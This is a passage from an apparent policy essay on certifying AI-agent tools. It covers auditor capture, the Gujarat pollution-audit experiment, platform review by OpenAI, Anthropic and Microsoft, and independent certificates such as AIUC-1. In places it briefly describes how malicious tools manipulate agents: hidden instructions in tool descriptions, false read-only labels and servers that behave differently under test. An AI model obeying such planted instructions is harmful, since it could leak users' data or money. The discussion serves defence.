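*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) suggests making certificates less precise. If a top grade is a less reliable sign of quality, buyers will pay a smaller premium for it, and sellers will offer smaller bribes. That may work for ordinary products, but a certificate that gets malware onto thousands of computers is valuable to an attacker however imprecise it is. Limiting what certified tools can access would reduce the attacker's gain more directly.

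A more common remedy is to ban certifiers from doing other business with their clients. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit. Strausz warns that this may backfire, because it reduces the future profit that auditors would lose by cheating. He overlooks that a client can also take its consulting work away from an auditor for being honest. Where clients are likely to do this, the ban makes capture harder.

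### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to keep certifiers honest comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state pollution regulator. Plants that might pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator, but the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

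The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers picked about half of them at random and put them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
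- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning their auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Finding | Old rules | New rules |
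|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. A lax limit cannot explain this, because the re-checkers' readings would then have clustered there too.

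The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The remaining cluster of reported values just under the limit suggests that some cheating continued.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most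 to lose from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when it began. Higher pay alone would probably have done little. In a study they cite of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. By their rough estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

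Gujarat later adopted much of the package. Guidelines from 2015 require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the scheme includes a preset fee and re-checks.

### What a tool directory could copy

A directory could easily assign testers at random and pay them from a central fund. The fee would have to rise with the size of the tool, because testers paid the same for a server with dozens of operations as for a page of instructions would test the server less thoroughly. Random assignment alone would not stop an attacker who had captured one of five testers, because the attacker could keep uploading the tool under new names, each time with a one-in-five chance of reaching that tester. To prevent this, the directory could check authors' identities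 and send near-identical files back to the tester who saw them first.

Re-checks are simpler for skills than for factories, where pollution changes from day to day, because a second tester can examine exactly the same files. In the earlier example of 100,000 tools, people reviewed about 6,600 that the scanner flagged, at a cost of about $160,000. Re-checking a random 20% of those reviews would take about 330 hours and add $33,000.

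Random re-checks would quickly expose a tester who passed everything without looking. About one flagged tool in 24 is malicious in that example, so 200 re-checks of the tester's work would turn up about eight malicious tools. Re-checks would do much less to deter a tester who is honest except when a particular attacker pays. Even a perfect re-check would have only a 20% chance of catching that one false pass, so a certifier with $150,000 at stake would expect to lose $30,000, which is less than the $100,000 bribe. A directory should therefore always get a second opinion before it clears a flagged tool that can reach money or passwords, and use random re-checks for the rest.

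Directories can also plant tests, which would have been difficult in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist David Rahman's theoretical argument that an employer should sometimes secretly change what an inspector is supposed to find and see whether the inspector reports it. A directory could do this by slipping disarmed malicious skills into each tester's queue. It would know the right answers, so it could pay testers a bonus for accuracy. The planted skills should include harmless ones that look suspicious, or testers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

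The fall in pollution may not carry over to plugins as well. An established company would have a reason to fix its plugin if an honest report could get it removed from the directory, but a criminal with a disposable account would upload another one.

### Overseeing the certifiers

Accreditation alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Under the old rules, each four-person audit team needed degrees in specified subjects and had to renew its certification every two years. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. An accreditation body for tool certifiers could have the same problem if it checked only qualifications and paperwork, so it would need to re-test some of the tools the certifiers had passed.

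Rotation did not solve the problem either. Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, but the plant chose the next firm, so auditors still gained from being known as lenient. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation around the time of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation also creates extra work, because each new auditor has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex settings should last longer than a year. For a large plugin that changes often, the directory could assign a tester for two years and then draw another at random.

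In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a permanent "auditor of auditors" to oversee the firms that check the leading AI developers. They modelled it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created to supervise the auditors of US listed companies. The new body would be a private non-profit, and its standards would need final government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. It could inspect an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. Because it would be private, it could compete for experts by paying more than a government agency.

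The proposal does not cover agent tools, but the same structure could supervise several competing tool certifiers. Its advocates want a large pool of auditors, whereas Strausz's model implies that very few is better. Random assignment and central payment reduce that conflict. If the overseer assigns the work and cuts off anyone who certifies falsely, a certifier's future income depends on accuracy, and no seller can take it away. Brundage and colleagues also want research into ways of paying auditors independently of the companies they audit, such as an industry levy or payment by insurers, but they do not yet recommend one.

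### Capture of the overseer

Sellers or certifiers can also capture the overseer. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. A central body is also a more valuable target than any one certifier, because whoever controls it can weaken the standard for everyone or use strict rules to keep out rivals.

Brundage and colleagues propose spreading control through several sources of funding, clear rules on conflicts of interest, and a board with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could take over. These measures make capture harder, but they could also make the certifier slow to update its rules while attackers change their methods every few weeks.

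The arrangements in Gujarat are a more practical defence. The colleges that re-checked the audits held certificates for a different class of plants, so they would never audit the plants in the study. Re-checks were also random and unannounced, which makes bribery more expensive. If a directory re-checked tools this way, an attacker who had bribed one tester would not know whether a second would examine the tool, or who it would be. If the directory drew the second tester from a pool of five, the attacker would have to pay all five or risk being caught.

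Outside researchers can also check an overseer's work when the evidence is public. Company audits rely on confidential records, so outsiders have to trust the overseer's account of them, but anyone can read most skills. Koi and Unit 42 found malicious skills on ClawHub without any official role. If an overseer published every verdict with the file's hash, outside researchers could expose a captured overseer in the same way. They could not do this for remote servers with private code, so oversight of certifiers matters most there, and the overseer would need its own access to those servers.

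## Review by the platform that runs the agent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each make a widely used agent and decide which outside tools appear in its directory, so they certify tools as well as list them. Unlike an outside laboratory, they can watch how a tool behaves for all their users and stop their agents from calling it.

### How OpenAI admits a plugin

The seller first proves its identity. OpenAI rejects any plugin published under a personal or business name the seller has not verified, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out the next steps. The seller uploads the plugin, and OpenAI automatically checks its listing details and any skills. If the plugin uses an MCP server, the seller proves control of the server's domain by posting a code there. OpenAI then connects to the server and scans the operations it offers.

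For a plugin with a server, the seller also supplies a test account, a video, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should not. In OpenAI's example, a note-taking plugin should not act on a request to transfer $100. A review team decides whether to approve the plugin, and the seller chooses when to publish it. No step involves a fee.

The seller writes the test cases, so they mostly show whether the plugin works. A note-taking plugin that secretly copied every note to a stranger could pass all eight. OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so buyers can't assume that a person has looked for hidden behaviour.

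OpenAI requires a new upload and a new review when a developer changes a plugin's skills or listing details. For a server, OpenAI compares the live operations every day with the approved definitions of their names, descriptions and parameters. New operations stay unavailable until they pass automated checks, and changed ones keep their old definitions until then.

OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool definitions but not of the server's code. A seller can therefore change what an approved tool does without changing its definition, and the change takes effect immediately. For example, a calendar server could start forwarding every meeting to another address. OpenAI's rules forbid hidden side effects like this, but comparing definitions would not reveal them.

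OpenAI investigates user reports and may remove any plugin at any time, for any reason, without notice. Sellers can appeal by replying to the rejection or removal email. If the daily scan holds back a change to an operation, the seller can also appeal through the submission site. Automatic updates then pause until the appeal ends.

### Anthropic's lighter and closer reviews

Anthropic's directory lists plugins and remote MCP servers, which Anthropic calls connectors. To submit a connector, a seller must have a paid Claude plan, fill in a form and accept seven policy statements. Anthropic then scans the connector automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. A human also reviews some connectors.

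Anthropic may later choose a connector for "Verified" review if its system flags the connector as highly useful to Claude users. Sellers cannot apply for this review. According to Anthropic, reviewers test whether each operation works. Every connector must meet the same published criteria, but only those in Verified review are guaranteed this test.

Under its review criteria, Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. It also rejects any operation that can both read and change data, because sellers must label each operation as read-only or destructive. Claude can run read-only operations without asking the user each time, so a false label could remove a confirmation that the user was relying on. A Community connector may reach users before anyone has run its operations to check the labels.

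The developer of a listed connector can add or change operations without resubmitting it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that phrase but still tells developers simply to deploy the change. A reviewer approves edits to the listing, including the operation names it shows.

Plugins get closer attention after listing. The seller must show that its GitHub account can change the plugin's repository, and the repository must be public before the plugin goes live. Anthropic scans each new version and passes it, fails it or holds it for a reviewer. By default, a version that passes goes live only when a reviewer publishes it, although Anthropic can let a seller's later versions go live automatically. The last published version stays available while a new one waits.

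Two of these rules make repeated attempts harder. If a published plugin fails a security scan, all its later versions wait until a reviewer clears it. An organisation can make only ten submissions in 24 hours. At that rate, the ClawHub account behind 314 malicious skills would have needed 32 days to submit them. A criminal with several accounts could submit them faster.

Sellers can appeal each decision about a plugin once. If a plugin leaves the directory, people who installed it stop receiving updates, and their copies "may be removed". This doesn't guarantee revocation, but it goes further than ClawHub's removal of a listing. Anthropic's directory terms also let the company remove any tool at any time, for any reason.

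### Microsoft's two routes

In February 2026, Microsoft described a certification process that involves more manual work. The publisher must complete business verification and own or control the server. After automated validation, Microsoft tests every operation with credentials the publisher supplies. It also tries normal, unusual and adversarial requests on servers that use AI or act on user data. Publishers who include their own test evidence may get a faster review.

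Publishers must resubmit a server when they add operations or make significant changes, and Microsoft says it monitors certified servers continuously. Microsoft tells publishers to fix problems found in review, but its page describes no appeal process. Certification and later updates are free for verified publishers.

Connectors reach the gallery for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by a separate route. This route is open only to sellers who already work with a Microsoft business development representative and have signed a legal agreement. Microsoft enables only operations that search for or fetch content. An administrator at each customer organisation must approve the connector before employees can use it.

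The restriction to search and fetch improves safety more than another scan would, because a mistaken or hijacked agent cannot use these tools to delete a file or send a payment. A search request can still leak confidential text to the seller's server. The business requirement excludes even careful hobbyists.

In 2026 Microsoft also began to let an approved tool's operations change after an agent is published. Under its older method, a developer packages the list of operations with the agent at publication. With dynamic tool discovery, the agent gets the list from the server while it runs. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, Microsoft screens changes before activating them and blocks those that fail. Microsoft's own published agents got the feature first.

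Administrators can still block an agent or connector, but they cannot turn off dynamic discovery separately. Instead of a fixed list of operations, they now see a note that the list is determined at runtime. If an administrator approves a tool for searching documents and the seller later adds a different one, the administrator has to rely on Microsoft's screening.

### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of servers, and other directories can build on its data. It checks who controls each server's name, but the seller provides the rest of the information. Model Context Protocol, the project behind the registry, leaves it to other directories to select and describe servers for their own users.

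The registry's moderation policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, usually relying on others to find them. They do not remove servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. A removed server's entry normally remains readable with the status "deleted", so a directory that copied the entry has to notice the change and act on it. Sellers can appeal by opening a GitHub issue.

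Anthropic does almost the reverse. It scans connectors before listing them but doesn't require sellers to prove that they own the server's domain. It asks only that the domain match the service. Buyers would be better off with both checks, because an impostor may run a server that looks safe, and the proven owner of a domain may still write harmful code.

### What the labels promise

The same word can stand for very different amounts of work. These are the promises and limits that the platforms themselves state:

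| Label or listing | What the platform promises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directory listing | The publisher is verified and the plugin met a minimum standard | Server code can change behind an approved definition |
| Anthropic "Community" connector | Anthropic screened it before listing | No in-depth review |
| Anthropic "Verified" connector | Anthropic tested its operations for quality and compatibility, and it met the directory policy at the time | Neither a security audit nor a guarantee of performance |
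| "Anthropic Verified" plugin | Anthropic did an additional review for quality and safety | Anthropic warns that its review has limits |
| Anthropic "Custom" connector | Nothing, because the user added it | No review |
| Microsoft certified server | It passed automated validation and manual tests of each operation | The publisher has to report significant changes |
| MCP Registry entry | The seller controlled the name | Little or no moderation |

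Anthropic has narrowed the meaning of its checkmark for connectors. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* stated that Anthropic had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". A July version of its *Connectors directory* listed security, reliability and compatibility. Anthropic now promises tests of quality and compatibility, and warns that verification is not a security audit. The new wording more accurately describes what a functional test can establish. But the symbol looks the same, so someone who learned its meaning in June would now expect too much from it.

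Neither label limits what a connector can reach. Anthropic notes that a Community connector has the same capabilities and access as any other once the user has connected it. The labels affect a few features, such as whether a connector can show embedded websites in Claude. A platform could make its labels more useful by tying them to permissions, for example by letting unreviewed connectors read data but not send messages.

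Anthropic's published position on fees and equal treatment is also partly out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that inclusion was free and "never will be" pay-to-play, and that everyone went through the same review process, with no expedited track. There is still no listing fee, though a seller needs a paid Claude plan to submit. But the directory now has two levels of review, and Anthropic chooses which connectors get one of them. Sellers cannot pay to be chosen, so the promise not to sell better treatment still seems to hold.

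### Why a platform would review carefully, and why it might not

A platform has good reasons to keep harmful tools out. If a plugin empties a user's bank account, the user is likely to blame the agent that ran it and may stop paying for the agent. The platform therefore has much more at stake than the fee for one review. It also collects no fee from sellers for passing their tools, so it lacks the simplest motive to inflate ratings.

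The platform can also learn a great deal about a tool after its release. Anthropic measures how many accounts use each listed connector, how often calls fail and which operations people use most. Calls to most remote connectors travel through Anthropic's own systems, so it can cut off a dangerous server there for everyone at once, whereas a testing laboratory would have to persuade each user to disconnect.

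However, the metrics Anthropic shows sellers mainly measure reliability. A connector that steals data on every successful call can still have a low error rate. Anthropic's directory ranking counts the accounts that sent a connector any message in the past 30 days, even those that never finished signing in. This kind of popularity is weak evidence of safety, so a platform would need to look for other warning signs, such as a calendar tool suddenly receiving much longer requests.

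A platform also gains from having a large catalogue. People may choose an agent because it works with the software they already use, and slow review leaves gaps in the catalogue that a competitor can fill. Listing connectors automatically and reviewing the most useful ones more closely is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it means that new tools from unknown authors, like those in the ClawHub campaign, get the least attention.

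A small calculation shows how much depends on who bears the loss. Let m be the chance that a tool is malicious, d the chance that a human review catches it, H the harm it would otherwise do, and C the cost of the review. The review is worth its cost to everyone together if

m × d × H > C,

but a platform that bears only a share s of the harm will pay for it only if

s × m × d × H > C.

Suppose that 0.3% of tools are malicious, each malicious tool would steal $100,000, and reviewing a tool costs $100 and has a 90% chance of catching it if it is malicious. On average, a review then prevents $270 of theft. A platform that bears a tenth of users' losses, for instance through cancelled subscriptions, saves only $27 per review, so it skips the review. Reviewing every tool pays off only if the platform bears at least 37% of the losses.

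The result is different for tools that a scanner has flagged. If one in 24 of those is malicious, a review prevents about $3,750 of theft on average, and the platform would pay for the review even if it bore only 3% of the losses. Self-interest can therefore explain why platforms commonly have software check every tool and people review the ones it flags, but it gives platforms little reason to look for attacks that the scanner misses.

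Platforms also use contracts to reduce their liability. Under Anthropic's directory terms, sellers must cover any claims against Anthropic that arise from their tools, and Anthropic has no obligation to monitor those tools. An established company may be able to pay such a claim, but a thief using a disposable account will not pay it.

Wrongly rejecting a tool hurts a platform even less than wrongly approving one. If it rejects one of fifty PDF skills by mistake, users will pick another, while the author loses the whole audience. Platforms therefore have a weak incentive to correct mistaken rejections of small sellers. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a review takes or accept requests to speed one up.

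### When the platform competes with the tools

Some rules for entering a directory protect users, some protect the platform's business, and some do both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* call for functions that its products do not already provide. This keeps out pointless duplicates, but it also lets OpenAI reject a plugin that does the same job as one of its own features, even if the plugin does it better. If OpenAI later builds a popular plugin's function into ChatGPT, the plugin may no longer meet the standard.

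OpenAI also restricts how sellers earn money. Plugins may sell physical goods but not subscriptions or other digital products, and they cannot link directly to a checkout page for an upgrade. OpenAI said in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), when it opened submissions, that it was exploring other ways to make money, including digital goods. If it takes a commission on sales, it will have a financial interest in approving tools that sell a lot, which would bring back some of the pressure created by fees from sellers.

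The ban on executing money transfers is easier to defend on safety grounds, since a hijacked payment tool can do serious damage in seconds. Anthropic has a similar ban and also bans connectors that generate images, video or audio with AI. OpenAI also forbids descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over others. Such text is unfair to rival sellers and can also harm users. For example, the money-radar skill harmed users by steering them to its author's referral links.

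OpenAI accepts some plugins with a different server address for each customer only from trusted developers it already has a relationship with. The security argument for this rule is that a known company is easier to hold responsible. But the rule also raises a question of fairness, because it gives established companies access to business customers that a new competitor cannot reach in the same way.

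### What older stores show

Voice-assistant skills are a close precedent, because most of their code also runs on the seller's servers. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) submitted skills designed to break the rules of Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, including some that asked children for personal information. Amazon approved all 234 Alexa skills, most on the first attempt. Google approved about two in five of the 381 it received.

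These results show how often reviews missed deliberate violations, which ordinary store statistics cannot show. But they date from 2020, and many of the violations concerned content and privacy rules rather than malware, so they can't be used as miss rates for today's plugin reviews. The method would still work well for plugins. With a platform's permission, outsiders could submit rule-breaking test plugins for review each year and publish the results.

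*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) covers 90,194 skills from Alexa stores in seven countries. It found that a seller could publish under any company's name and could change a skill's server code after approval so that the skill asked users for information it had not requested before. OpenAI's identity and domain checks address the false names, but the code on a remote MCP server can still change after approval.

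The Alexa study also looked for skills whose spoken names imitated those of other skills and found no substantial abuse, so a gap in review doesn't always lead to an attack. But agent tools are probably a more attractive target than voice skills, since they often have access to files, passwords and payment accounts.

Apple's and Google's app stores publish much larger numbers. According to its 2024 transparency report, Apple received about 7.8 million app submissions that year and rejected 1.9 million, roughly a quarter. It also removed more than 80,000 apps. Google says that in 2024 it kept 2.36 million rule-breaking apps out of its Play store and banned 158,000 developer accounts. The 2025 figures were 1.75 million apps and more than 80,000 accounts.

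Google says its totals fell because deterrence led fewer criminals to try, but they could also have fallen because more criminals got through or because Google changed what it counted. Rejections cover much more than malware, including apps that crash or lack a proper privacy policy, and one app may account for several rejections if its developer keeps resubmitting it.

A store can reject more malicious apps than another and still let more through. Suppose one store receives 100 malicious apps and blocks 90, while another receives 10,000 and blocks 900. The second can advertise ten times as many blocked apps, although it let through 9,100 and the first let through ten. Buyers need to know the share of malicious apps a store misses, which a platform can estimate from later removals, planted tests and random re-checks.

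### The competition objection

A platform that sells its own products can exclude a rival and call it a security decision. Apple's treatment of parental-control apps shows how hard it is to separate security motives from commercial ones. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps of this type since adding its own screen-time controls to the iPhone in 2018. Apple replied that many of the apps used a technology meant for company-owned phones, and that this technology gave the apps' makers too much control over children's devices. The risk was real, but Apple had allowed the apps for years, and it soon changed its rules to permit the technology under certain conditions.

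The European Union's Digital Markets Act tries to limit such conflicts. It applies to large digital companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals. It must give businesses access to its app store on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and provide a way to settle disputes. Owners of designated operating systems must also allow other companies' apps and app stores, though they can take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

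The act can cover app stores and virtual assistants, so its rules could reach the directory of a widely used agent. But they bind a platform only for the services that the Commission has designated. The owner of a smaller directory could still favour its own tools unless doing so broke ordinary competition law.

American courts have treated Apple's and Google's app stores differently. In a case brought by the game company Epic, they largely upheld Apple's control over iPhone apps and accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for it. In Epic's case against Google, a jury found in 2023 that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The trial judge's 2024 order required Google to carry rival stores but allowed it to screen them for security, provided it could show that its measures were strictly necessary and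 narrowly tailored.

Defenders of platform review answer that someone must be able to block dangerous tools quickly. Users can't inspect a remote server, and an attack on agents can spread to thousands of machines before a court or regulator can act. Also, if an agent accepts tools from every directory, a seller rejected by one can move to the most lenient. The July campaign on skills.sh makes this a practical worry.

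This is a good argument for letting a platform block malware, but not for letting it ban competing features or subscription sales. Apple has had to separate the two in the European Union, where it gives apps sold outside its store a basic security check, called notarization, without applying all of its store rules. An agent platform could likewise apply one published security standard to every tool and apply its commercial rules only to tools in its own directory.

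Appeals would need to change as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both hear appeals against their own decisions, which is quick but leaves a rival's complaint with the company that may benefit from the rejection. An outside panel could hear appeals only when the rejected tool competes with one of the platform's products. The platform could keep the tool blocked during the panel's review, as long as it had to give a specific security reason and the panel had a short deadline.

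### Tools from outside the directory

Users can avoid most of this review by adding a tool themselves. Anyone with a connector's web address can enter it in Claude as a custom connector, and Anthropic runs it on the same infrastructure as a listed one. A seller can provide a link that fills in the address, but the user has to confirm it. Claude never suggests custom connectors in a conversation, so the seller has to find users some other way.

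Sometimes the more powerful version of a tool is outside the directory. Anthropic lets a seller list a connector with safe settings and give business customers a separate address with wider permissions, which they add as a custom connector. This is convenient for companies that can do their own vetting, but the review of the listed version does not cover the separate address.

OpenAI's rules can have a similar effect. Its public directory does not accept plugins with lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. OpenAI tells sellers who depend on hooks to distribute the plugin for manual installation in the desktop version of Codex, its coding agent. The ban keeps a risky feature out of the directory, but users who want it have to install the plugin without the directory's checks.

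A tool can also fall outside the platform's review without the user doing anything. If a seller changes the server address in its Claude listing, existing connections keep using the old address and Anthropic shows them as custom. The change is usually routine maintenance, but if a warning appears after every routine move, people will learn to ignore it and may miss a case where someone else has taken over the old address.

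Companies have better controls than individuals do. In Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must add a connector for the organisation before members can use it. Microsoft was introducing controls that let administrators allow or block particular MCP servers.

Banning outside tools would hurt people who write their own and companies with private systems, and it would give the platform control over every competitor. The platform could instead check each outside tool against a shared list of known malicious ones, much as Koi's Clawdex does for skills. This would let it block a tool it had already removed from its own directory, without having to approve other tools or promise that they were safe. An independent body could maintain the list so that no platform could quietly add a rival to it.

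## Testing by independent laboratories

An independent laboratory has no agent or directory of its own, so it gains nothing by keeping out a platform's competitors. Users of any agent can also use its results, whereas Microsoft's certification of a server does little for someone who uses Claude. Governments and manufacturers have relied on such laboratories for decades, and the first certificates for AI agents use parts of the same system.

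### From standard to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a portable electric heater for use in American offices. Committees of manufacturers, testers, officials and users write a safety standard for heaters, which the non-profit UL Standards & Engagement publishes. The company chooses from about twenty laboratories that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has accepted as competent and independent. It might pick UL Solutions, the commercial successor to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), or a competitor such as Intertek. The company sends the laboratory samples and pays for the tests.

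The laboratory examines the heater's wiring and materials and simulates likely accidents, such as tipping it over or draping cloth across it. If the heater passes, the laboratory records the approved design and lets the company put a certification mark on the product. After certification, inspectors conduct surveillance by visiting the factory unannounced, often four times a year, and comparing the heaters on the production line with the approved design. If the company has switched to a cheaper thermostat without approval, the laboratory can withdraw the mark. OSHA audits the laboratories and can revoke its recognition of them.

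A laboratory could handle a skill in much the same way. Surveillance would cost far less, because a hash comparison at each installation would replace the factory visits. For a remote server, inspectors would need access to the seller's own systems.

### Three older schemes

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the laboratory | Usual cost and time | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, for security products | The seller, from a list of licensed laboratories | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars, and several months to more than a year | Usually up to five years, for the tested version |
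| App Defense Alliance, for mobile and cloud apps | The seller, from a list of authorised laboratories | Under $1,000 for a light check, tens of thousands for a thorough one, and usually weeks | One year |
| UL, for electrical goods | The seller, who can also use a competing laboratory | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, and weeks to months | As long as the product passes factory inspections |

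All three leave the choice of laboratory to the seller, so all three are open to shopping for a lenient one.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart-card chips. The seller specifies the version to test and the threats it should resist, often by adopting a profile that a government has approved. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national agency reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. About thirty countries accept one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations.

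A product can meet its profile and still be unsafe in ordinary use. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 at level 4 of 7. The profile assumed well-managed users who meant no harm and made only casual attempts to get around security. These assumptions did not hold on the internet, and Microsoft kept fixing serious flaws in Windows 2000 for years. Each fix changed the software, so customers had to choose between the version the laboratory had tested and the one with fewer known flaws.

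More demanding evaluations have missed serious flaws too. In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University found that certified chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024 the security laboratory NinjaLab found another flaw in Infineon's encryption software, which had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, there was a 98% chance that at least one would find it. But the evaluators probably used similar methods and relied on earlier results for the same component. Sending an agent tool to several laboratories would likewise add little if they all ran the same scanners.

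The App Defense Alliance is the closest precedent for agent tools. Google founded it with three security companies in 2019, and it now belongs to the Linux Foundation. Its cloud assessment covers outside services that request access to, for example, a user's Gmail, as many agent plugins do. Google requires a yearly assessment of services that request its most sensitive permissions and pass the data through their own servers.

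When Google announced this requirement, it told developers to expect to pay $15,000 to $75,000 or more. IFTTT, which links online services, dropped most of its Gmail functions in March 2019, saying that keeping them under the new rules would have required major changes. The alliance later introduced lighter assessments based on automated scans, and laboratories have sold these for under $1,000. The lower price keeps small developers in the market, but a scan for common coding flaws will not detect a company that misuses mail it has permission to read.

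UL's oldest problem is that a dishonest manufacturer can cheat on the test. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with UL's label. In 1980 its new owner disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained many of its listings through deceptive practices. The seller of a remote server could cheat more easily, by recognising the laboratory's account and changing how the server behaves during tests.

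Standards can also arrive late. Hoverboards were catching fire in 2015, but UL did not publish requirements for their electrical systems until early 2016. That July, manufacturers recalled about half a million of them. Skills became a target even faster, with ClawHavoc beginning about three months after Anthropic introduced the format.

Electrical products are easier to test than AI agents' tools. A heater's faults do not change in response to the test, and the factory has to keep producing the same heater for the certification mark to stay valid. Agent tools change every few weeks even when their authors are honest, and malicious authors study the test to evade it.

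### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The best-established independent certificate for AI agents in 2026 is AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It covers named agents, and the seller decides which to submit. In August, the accounting firm KPMG obtained it for aIQ Capture, an agent it had developed (KPMG, 2026). The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or obey planted instructions.

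AIUC's team first looks for gaps in a seller's safeguards and helps fix them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that helped develop the standard. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence, which includes production code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, one of the audit firms. AIUC tests the agent, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The alliance says the whole process takes four to eight weeks, while Fin, a company that holds the certificate, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that it can take up to ten. A certificate lasts twelve months, with new technical tests at least every three months.

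UiPath, which makes business automation software, became the first enterprise platform to earn AIUC-1 certification in March 2026. Brandon Sneider's April 2026 overview of the certification market reports that the audit covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios across three products. Other holders include Fin, the coding products Cursor and Lovable, and the legal assistant Harvey. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reports that the finance-software company BlackLine earned the certification in November.

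AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The first update of 2026 added controls for MCP security, third-party risk and agents' identities. These updates help the standard keep up with new attacks, but an eleven-month-old certificate may be based on a version that AIUC has since revised three times. A buyer would need to ask for the certificate, the version of the standard it was based on and the latest quarterly test.

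The programme had only one auditor, Schellman, in February 2026, but by November at least five other firms had joined, including BDO and Grant Thornton. A new auditor starts with provisional accreditation and has to complete a witness audit, in which an observer watches it work. Sensiba gained full accreditation on 4 November. In October, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a partnership between AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports.

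### Too many jobs in one company

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for certified agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings that bond issuers pay for. He points out that the agent's seller picks the auditor and, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", has a lot of freedom over what the audit covers.

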